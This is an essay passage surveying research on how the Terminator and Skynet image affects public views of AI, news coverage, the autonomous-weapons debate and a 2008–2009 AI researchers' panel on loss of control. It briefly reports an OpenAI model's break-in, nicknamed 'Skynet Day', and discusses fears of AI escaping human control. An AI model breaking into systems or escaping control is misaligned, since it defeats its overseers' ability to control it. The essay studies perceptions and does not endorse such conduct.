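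Cave and colleagues worried that picturing AI as a robot could make the public think about armed machines and overlook biased software. That is possible, but people who answer "robot" might equally be thinking of R2-D2 or a machine in a car factory, so the answer shows only that they imagine AI with a body.

### Eight stories about AI

Cave and colleagues also showed eight short statements, in random order, to every respondent who had heard of AI. Four expressed hopes common in fiction, and the other four expressed the matching fears. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea before, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

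| What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Make people too reliant on machines, and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
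| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Let people live for ever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

People rated their feelings and estimates of likelihood on ten-point scales. These percentages count only the three points at each end, so they leave out the many people who answered in the middle.

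The researchers called the third statement "Uprising", but it says only that computers might become more powerful than us. Someone could believe that and still expect computers to run hospitals well, so the 30 per cent who thought it likely were not all expecting Skynet. But 45 per cent were concerned about the idea and only 7 per cent were excited, so most people with strong feelings about it did see it as a threat.

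Two other statements caused more concern. Both were about machines replacing people, at work or in their private lives, which isn't what happens in the *Terminator* films. Cave and colleagues admitted that they had accidentally mixed relationships into the statement about jobs, so the two results are hard to separate. The statement about smarter weapons is the closest to what the Pentagon wants from Skynet in the 1991 film. Cave and colleagues counted it among the hopes, but twice as many people were concerned about it as excited. It still caused less concern than the idea of computers becoming more powerful than us.

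The survey also suggests that few people had heard of the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil. Only 13 per cent had heard that AI might make people more machine than human, less than a third of the share who had heard that computers might become more powerful than humans. Most people with strong feelings about merging with machines disliked the idea.

About 8 per cent of survey respondents expressed anxiety when asked simply to explain what AI was, and 36 answers were little more than "scary" or "creepy". Nearly 62 per cent felt unable to influence how AI would develop. When people explained why, they talked about their age, their lack of expertise, and companies and governments that never listen. These reasons differ from the one a viewer of the films might have, which is that the characters in the 2003 film only delay Skynet.

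### Whether science-fiction viewers fear AI more

Nader and colleagues found that respondents who said they got information about AI from entertainment, about 46 per cent of the total, were no more likely than the rest to say that AI could take over the world. If films had taught people to expect an AI takeover, that view should have been more common in this group.

People who got their information from entertainment were more likely to say that AI could replace human jobs, but so were people who got it from the news, by about the same amount. Most respondents had more than one source, which makes it hard to separate the influence of each. They also had to judge where their ideas came from, which they may not remember.

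Nader and colleagues did find a link with realism. They reported that people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe it could take over the world. The counts they published work out at 24 per cent of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic and 19 per cent of the 175 who found them unrealistic. A gap of that size between two such groups could easily be chance, although the researchers reported the relationship as statistically significant. (The other respondents had no firm view on realism and don't appear in those counts.)

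The same comparison shows a much clearer difference in optimism. Among people who took a side, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI, compared with 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. If fiction mainly frightened the people who believed it, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps those who found the portrayals realistic had different fiction in mind. Asked about particular titles, 35 per cent called the *Terminator* films realistic and 49 per cent called them unrealistic, while *Black Mirror* and *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, were rated more realistic.

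Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday of that kind was realistic. This person's version had little to do with the film and was closer to Wiener's bottle factory. The participant imagined a very clever machine that was stupid in some other way and accidentally turned the world to ash while "trying to optimize some product".

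Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, in the autumn of 2020, which let them study how opinions changed. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4. They also recorded how often people watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology, each on a scale from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change in support. Following technology news predicted a positive change, with a difference of about 0.3 points between the least and most frequent followers.

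The effect of science fiction seemed to depend on what else people did. If *N* is a person's score for following technology news and *T* the score for talking about technology, one extra step of science-fiction viewing went with a change in later support of:

0.02 + 0.06*N* − 0.09*T*

That is a gain of 0.20 for someone who followed the news nearly every day and rarely talked about technology, and a loss of 0.25 for someone with the opposite habits. Brewer and colleagues had expected the gain, because the news was mostly favourable at the time and might have led viewers to dwell on the friendlier machines. The loss could mean that people who discuss films with their friends dwell on the frightening ones. However, adding all the combined effects to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

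A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults found even less sign of fear among frequent science-fiction viewers when it asked about developing technology to upload human minds. Respondents were slightly against it on average, at 1.72 on the same scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. But support was about 0.3 points higher for each step up in science-fiction viewing, even though some of the best-known stories on the subject, such as "White Christmas", are horrifying. Frequent viewers were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would succeed. Their greater support may simply reflect that people already drawn to strange technologies watch more science fiction.

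### Terminator pictures and the news

Sam Altman has complained that every early article about OpenAI carried the same Terminator photo, and other people in the field have similar complaints. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a small interview study, nine of ten British researchers and four of eight Canadians talked about exaggeration in public accounts of AI. One described "a culture of reporting artificial intelligence as though" it came from films. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that the dominant stories came from science fiction, and that talk of superintelligence could distract people from existing problems.

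News coverage was more optimistic than these complaints suggest. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's 2017 analysis of thirty years of *New York Times* articles found that they were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, according to Kelley and colleagues. The subjects linked with AI changed from space weapons in 1986 to chess in 1996, search engines in 2006 and driverless vehicles in 2016, according to Nader and colleagues' summary of the analysis. One newspaper can't represent the whole press, but Brewer and colleagues found a similar balance in news from March to October 2020. About 55 per cent of the coverage presented AI as a way of improving life, and 33 per cent as something that might get out of control or cause a disaster.

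The public's first thoughts about AI were more negative than the news coverage. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, 13 per cent of respondents described AI as a danger of that kind and 9 per cent as a source of progress. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to mention the danger, so films may not explain the difference. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both the danger and the progress. A simpler explanation is that readers remember an alarming article better than several pleasant ones.

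An optimistic article can still have a frightening picture above it, and a survey of words would miss the picture. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested such pictures in an experiment with the 1,936 Americans in the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly varied what came with it:

- the text was a sentence saying that AI could improve lives, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences or neither;
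- the pictures showed everyday assistants (an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo), friendly personal robots, or film villains, or there were no pictures.

The villains in the study by Bingaman and colleagues were a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, a robot from the *Avengers* films. Afterwards, participants said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

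The pictures alone had no clear effect. The sentences had a small effect, with average support of 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the gloomy one. The text and pictures also interacted. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the everyday assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the gloomy sentence with the Terminator and Ultron. These two groups differed in both text and pictures, so the pictures alone do not explain the gap of about half a point. Even the lowest score was slightly more favourable than neutral.

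This is the most direct evidence about the Terminator photo, and it suggests that the photo does more to reinforce a warning than to frighten people who are reading about something else. But it is a weak test of the complaint, because people saw the pictures once, next to a sentence or two, and answered immediately. We can't tell from this how seeing the same skull above a hundred articles over ten years would affect someone. Most respondents had probably seen the Terminator before, so one more look may have added little.

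In *Meaning Through Fiction*, a study from the mid-2010s, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other film was a comedy about time travel with no robots. Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* said they had a much clearer idea of what care robots could do than the other students did, and the difference remained two weeks later.

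This experiment can look like proof that a film made people more willing to use robots, but the two audiences didn't differ significantly in their willingness. The difference was 0.16 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.25, so it could easily have been zero. What Appel and colleagues found was an indirect path, which multiplies three numbers:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more points on a measure of how well robots fitted a person's own outlook, and each point on that measure went with 0.79 more points of willingness. People were randomly assigned to films, but not to levels of clarity or fit, so the last two numbers are correlations. Appel and colleagues suggested that understanding robots better might also put some people off, which would cancel part of the gain. The film's robot is likeable,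 and the researchers thought a film about dangerous technology might have had worse results.

Outside the laboratory, people use fiction to object to particular machines. New York's police acquired robot dogs from Boston Dynamics in 2020. They reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people, and city council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the project. The contract ended in April 2021. Nader and colleagues cite this as a reason for designers to know science fiction. The episode gave opponents a quick way to say what they disliked, though they might have objected to police robots anyway.

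### Why bad futures are easier to describe

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked whether fiction affects what people can imagine, whereas most researchers in this area have asked whether it makes people afraid. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, 30 between October 2021 and April 2022 and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, neither of which they had to consider likely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

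Students imagined bad futures easily, and often drew them from films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the sample used a film title as shorthand, and one student's whole description of the bad future was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague or modest, such as better healthcare or homes in which robots did the washing-up, and only a few students mentioned a film when describing them. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of attractive stories about the future.

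Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, far more than in the surveys. But the interviews lasted at least half an hour and asked students to imagine futures, which nearly amounts to asking for science fiction. Only 15 students said they liked the genre. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students denied any influence, though seven of them had brought up science fiction.

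The students' answers support the third step of the usual explanation and cast doubt on the fourth. They remembered the Terminator at once, but either didn't expect a machine uprising or thought it might happen in a hundred or two hundred years. Most believed the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. A few disliked the gloom so much that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, in which case the Skynet image could make them less worried than they should be.

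It is less certain that films caused the gap. Bad futures may be easier to describe because more films show them, or because trouble makes a better story, which is also why film-makers prefer it. One student pointed out that a world where everyone is happy has little drama. A comparison with people who know few such films would help, but Budapest students grow up with Hollywood films too. The sample is also small and doesn't represent Hungary or other countries.

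The interviews show what changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first group had little experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri, which several didn't consider real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas. Many in the second group had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and the group relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. Students in the first group often assumed machines would not be truly creative for the foreseeable future, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the second round.

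The surveys by Cave, Nader, Brewer and their colleagues all date from before that change. They are good evidence of what people thought when AI was still mostly something they had heard about, but much weaker evidence of what people think now that they use it at work. Using AI didn't always make the films seem less realistic. Some of the Budapest students thought that if a machine could already talk this well, the stories might have been right.

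### Countries, jobs and "Skynet Day"

In July 2019, in the largest of the older surveys, Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings came to mind when they heard of AI. They sorted the answers into groups, and one answer could belong to several. In a separate question, they asked what AI would do to society in the long term.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Mostly good for society |
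|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 9% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% | 21% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% | 23% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% | 38% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% | 51% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% | 37% |

Across all eight countries, 40 per cent of respondents said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as from television reports (42 per cent) or social media (45 per cent). Only 13 per cent had learned about it by using products that contain AI. Kelley and colleagues thought the worry in Australia, Canada and the United States was consistent with claims that the media there emphasised threats.

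Fiction is a poor explanation for the pattern as a whole. French people were as worried as Americans, so the cause can't be only the English-language press. Hollywood films are also widely watched in countries where people worry less about AI. To show that the films caused the worry, researchers would have to find more of it in countries where people had seen more of them, after allowing for differences in wealth, work and experience of technology. South Koreans, for example, live in the country with the most robots per worker, and often talked about AI as a household convenience.

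Some of the difference may come from who answered. The Indian and Nigerian respondents were about 30 years old on average, and roughly two-thirds of them were men. In Australia, Canada, the United States and France, the average age was 43 or 44, and the sexes were about equal. In American surveys, younger people and men tend to be more positive about AI. Kelley and colleagues warn that their online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria don't represent those countries' whole populations, and that Indian panelists tend to give answers they think will please.

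The table also leaves out mentions of "Skynet or Terminator", because Kelley and colleagues put them in a fourth group, Futuristic, which it doesn't include. Someone who answered only "Skynet" was therefore counted as thinking of the future, not as worried. One Australian was clearer and wrote that AI might be the start of something amazing or "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a more recent review of American and British polls, found that awareness and use of AI were rising. Opinion was mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern, but the polls gave conflicting results on how it was changing, so they don't show a simple rise in fear. Comparisons with the surveys of 2019 are also difficult because the questions have changed. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports the views of 3,513 UK residents in November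 2024 on eight uses of AI, not the eight stories that Cave and colleagues had asked about.

Open-ended questions may be a better way to track how people picture AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over twelve months and studied the metaphors people used for AI. Neither metaphor in the title resembles Skynet, since a tool has no plans of its own and a thief wants to take what people have, not to exterminate them.

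Job losses from AI are now a major worry in Britain. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* describes a 2026 study in which half the public thought these losses would do more economic harm than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving before workers could recover. One in five people, and one in three university students, expected jobs to disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest. Nearly six in ten people agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs by about 2030.

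The *Terminator* films can't have taught people to fear losing their jobs to AI, because nobody in them loses a job to Skynet. The worry isn't new. In Cave and colleagues' 2019 survey, the statement most respondents had heard was about machines replacing people. In 2020, more than half of Nader and colleagues' respondents said AI could replace jobs, while 19 per cent said it could take over the world. News is a likelier influence than films, but it doesn't fully explain the worry, since the students in the 2026 study were more than twice as likely as the general public to believe, wrongly, that graduate vacancies had risen since 2022.

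Fear of losing control of AI is harder to assign to one source, because real events can now remind people of the film, as the OpenAI model's break-in did on "Skynet Day" in July 2026. The nickname shows that the film was still the quickest comparison 42 years after its release, but not that it made people more afraid, since a break-in by an AI model would be alarming under any name. To separate the film's effect from the incident's, pollsters would need answers to the same question from before and after the incident, and an experiment in which people read the same account with or without the name "Skynet Day".

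## The Terminator image in the debate on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about machines that can pick and attack targets by themselves. Half read about "weapons" and half about "lethal robots", and the wording made almost no difference to their answers. Even so, campaigners, officials and journalists have argued for more than a decade about whether *The Terminator* distorts the debate on autonomous weapons.

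### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon can select a target and attack it without anyone approving that particular attack. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a person first activates the weapon, which then compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of its targets. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot decides when to fire.

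Skynet decides for itself to go to war and builds its own army, whereas people decide to use an autonomous weapon and choose where to send it. Such a weapon does not need general intelligence, and some use no AI at all. For example, a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship could count as an autonomous weapon.

The main worries are therefore also different. An autonomous weapon might mistake a tractor for a tank, and it might then be unclear who was to blame. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that these rules are difficult to follow with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict.

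People also use the name Skynet for systems that are not autonomous weapons. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under the name Lavender. Lavender is an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts examine the suggested targets independently. If so, people still choose whom to attack, though they could approve mistaken suggestions by reviewing them too quickly.

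### How campaigners used the films

*The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter's article for the political science website Good Authority, reports that journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, six years before there was a campaign against them. In 2009 a group of worried scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They asked established disarmament groups for help, but the groups refused because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. If Carpenter is right about their reasons, the films may have delayed the campaign.

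In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm they did. Despite the subtitle, none of its arguments were about machines rebelling.

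The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated, began in April 2013. That November, 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

Critics soon accused the campaigners of frightening people. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex subject. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* complains that endless *Terminator* references hamper policy debates, and blames activists for them.

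In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) judged such claims by interviewing leading campaigners and watching them at work. She had already argued in a 2014 article that campaigners adopted the name "killer robots" because they couldn't escape the comparison. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, borrowed a lesson from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought it best to mention science fiction once and then move on to the real world.

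The campaigners used the term "killer robots" in press releases, but spoke to diplomats and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said they had told journalists from the start that "we're not talking about the Terminator".

At the experts' meeting in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. By her account, the speakers who brought up science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to make the campaigners' fears look like hype. Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective". The *Wall Street Journal* ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture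 from *The Terminator*.

Although campaigners kept films out of their legal case, they were sometimes willing to use them to attract attention. The bibliography of Carpenter's 2016 article lists two 2014 pieces by Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". In January 2013, Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, made a *Terminator* video to argue on a legal blog for a ban on autonomous weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter stresses that Malinowski made the video in a personal capacity, and suggests that jokes of this kind can calm an angry argument.

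### General Selva's "Terminator conundrum"

The best-known use of the image by an official came from General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second most senior officer in the American armed forces. In a talk on 21 January 2016, transcribed in Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he said engineers could already build vehicles that steered themselves on land, at sea and in the air. He considered it a harder question whether people were willing to let such machines attack an enemy, and called this the "terminator conundrum". He also asked how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind", assuming it had one.

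The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that smart naval mines already explode when they detect a particular sound. Selva replied that those were "robotic, but not intelligent", because engineers write all the rules and test the weapon until they know precisely what it will do. He was willing to let a weapon learn to recognise a target, but he wanted a person to decide whether to attack it.

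Selva was therefore worried about machines that nobody could predict rather than machines that hate people. His concern was closer to Wiener's example of the checkers program, which beat its programmer with a strategy nobody had given it. It was also narrower than the subject of the Geneva talks, where a weapon can count as autonomous even if it cannot learn.

Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) took its title from Selva's phrase and reported his talk the same day, with a still of the robot army from the third film. Later that year, *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously* (Mulrine Grobe, 2016) described a military network that becomes self-aware and attacks people, and quoted Selva: "we're a decade or so away from that capability". A decade has now passed without such a network. Activists do say that drones able to choose and strike targets have appeared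 in a few conflicts, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but armed forces have not adopted them widely.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, used the image because he was worried about what would happen if a rival adopted Terminator-like weapons first. Reynolds (2023) quotes him asking what America should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Selva, by contrast, wanted the country to consider whether to adopt such weapons itself.

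Neither remark shows that the films changed policy. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, so it was dealing with the problem before Selva gave it a memorable name. Kellman and Bahr write that American officials still sometimes use *Terminator* terms when they discuss the ethics of military AI, but the only official they quote doing so is Selva, ten years earlier.

### Whether the name "killer robots" changes opinion

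Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, was struck by how much the films influenced the debate. In a passage from his book that ICDS (2018) quotes, he wondered whether people would fear such machines at all if Cameron had never made the films. That question can't be tested directly, but Carpenter's survey tested the effects of the name and of reminding people of the films.

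Carpenter published her first survey results in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013). Of the 1,000 Americans surveyed, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons (nearly 40 per cent of all respondents strongly), 26 per cent favoured them and 18 per cent were unsure. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

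The test of the name appears in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. It had two parts, each of which divided the sample into two groups of 500:

- The first question asked what people thought of the machines. One group read dry military language about "weapons", and the other read about "lethal robots".
- The second asked whether they supported a campaign for a ban. One group read about "autonomous weapons", and the other about "killer robots".

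Carpenter found almost no difference between the groups, and the small difference was within the survey's margin of error. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the machines themselves are frightening, regardless of the name used for them.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. The name "killer robots" could also have frightened some people and amused others, which might have left the average unchanged. A reader of Carpenter's Duck of Minerva article on the test thought the name might make the subject sound silly, and she replied that she had been looking for either effect.

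The survey also asked which popular films people had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half the respondents answered this before the questions about weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The order made no significant difference, and people who had seen *The Terminator* were about as opposed to the weapons as people who hadn't.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority. It again used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, half of whom answered the film questions first. Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first.

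Some of this difference may come from whatever attracts people to science fiction. The effect of the reminder is harder to explain that way, because the researchers chose the order of the questions. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and results from a small part of a sample often don't reappear in later surveys. The numbers and design match those of the 2013 survey so closely that the two analyses probably used the same answers, in which case the second is not an independent test.

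The reasons people gave also suggest that films played a small part. When Carpenter sorted the first 500 explanations, the most common objection was that a machine could not match human judgement of a situation. Other people mentioned accountability, empathy and the risk of error. Few referred to science fiction, though one person who was unsure about the weapons wrote that they sounded like "the terminator in real life".

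### The argument over "public conscience"

Polls matter in this debate because of the Martens clause in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war. When no specific rule covers a situation, the clause still protects people under the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that many people were shocked by the idea of machines deciding to kill, and that governments should take this into account. Carpenter ran her survey to find out how common that reaction was.

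In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to relying on answers that people give without context. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and found 48 per cent opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Support was higher among respondents he told that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, since opinion depended so much on the circumstances.

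Carpenter replied in Duck of Minerva that people often give the answer a leading question invites. She also thought Horowitz had described only the possible advantages of the weapons and left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Her main objection was that "conscience" means what people think is right, even when something else would be more useful. She compared his scenarios to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works.

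Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had not described them as worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. Most people know little about the subject and will hear about it from politicians and campaigners, so he thought their first reaction might not last. A plain question also has problems. For example, a pacifist who opposes all weapons would count as an opponent of autonomous weapons.

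Carpenter accepted that polls are a crude measure and that a global standard needs more than American data, but she maintained that Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off" when answering. The two were largely arguing about different questions. Horowitz's results are a better guide to what might happen in a political campaign, and Carpenter's to what people object to before anyone tries to persuade them.

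In these two sets of results, information about protecting troops changed people's answers, but the words "killer robots" did not measurably do so. People seem to respond more to what a weapon would do than to what it is called. A newer experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China addressed some of the gaps Carpenter had found. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risks of targeting affected support in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy, a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference.

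The wording of the question may also explain why polls give such different impressions. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 per cent of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported them, in a poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question called it a "defense system", which probably made it sound more acceptable.

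Jungherr and colleagues also asked about the risks of AI, including loss of control and threats to human existence. Those who saw the greatest risks were slightly more supportive of military AI, once the researchers had allowed for their other attitudes. They should have been the most opposed if the Skynet image turned people against military AI by making AI seem dangerous. Some may have thought that their country needed a powerful technology because its rivals would have it. Some people may also tend to choose high numbers on every question.

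### The rules in 2026

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons yet, although the general laws of war apply to them. Most negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The delegates decided to spend two more years working out an agreement. A group of government experts will recommend whether the agreement should be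 binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The Red Cross wants the agreement to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

The United Nations General Assembly, where no single country can block a resolution, has voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records votes of 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an agreement. None of these votes created binding rules on the weapons.

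In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on a subject closer to the plot of *Terminator 2*, in which humans no longer make strategic defence decisions. It demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing human control, since President Biden had agreed with President Xi of China in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Still, the resolution won far fewer votes than the ones on autonomous weapons, which is hard to explain if governments were voting with the films in mind.

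The image has had more success with the press. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they chose the name "killer robots" mainly to interest journalists, and headlines about the 2026 conference still used it. Nobody has measured how much coverage the name added, and the press had been using the Terminator image for years before the campaign began. The image helped make the subject easy to report, but there is little evidence that it changed most people's opinion of the weapons and no evidence that it changed the rules.

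## How the image affected what AI researchers took seriously

In 2008, partly because of films, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI research, including whether people might lose control of AI. The panel thought a large-scale loss of control unlikely and wanted scientists to reassure the public. Some people who worry about AI blame films for this kind of reaction, and think Skynet made the subject so disreputable that safety research started years late. The panel's history gives that claim a little support, but slow progress in AI explains more of the delay.

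### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, thought the society would have to say something "sooner or later". He explained in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. Some of their ideas reminded him of the Rapture. On its page about the project, AAAI listed three sources of the worry: Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's writings on the singularity, and popular films, which it didn't name, with "attention-catching plots" about machines that escape human control.

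Horvitz ran the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and 23 other scientists joined them. They included Andrew Ng, an expert on machine learning; Margaret Boden, who had written about minds and machines since the 1970s; and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. The panel did not include Vinge, Omohundro or anyone from the Singularity Institute, so it lacked the best-known advocates of the ideas it discussed.

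After several months of emails and telephone calls, nineteen panel members met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers chose it partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of experiments that moved genes between organisms. But Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), stressed the differences. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had already halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers openly considered their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

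A subgroup under David McAllester, who led a computer science institute in Chicago, dealt with the fears. The interim report attributes the popular hope of utopia to Kurzweil and other writers, and the fear of catastrophe to "popular novels and movies" about people losing control of robots. This is lopsided, because Wiener, Good and Omohundro had all argued in print that such machines could be dangerous. The members reviewed earlier work on the intelligence explosion, but the report doesn't explain which arguments they rejected or why.

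Overall, the members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on problems that people could already address.

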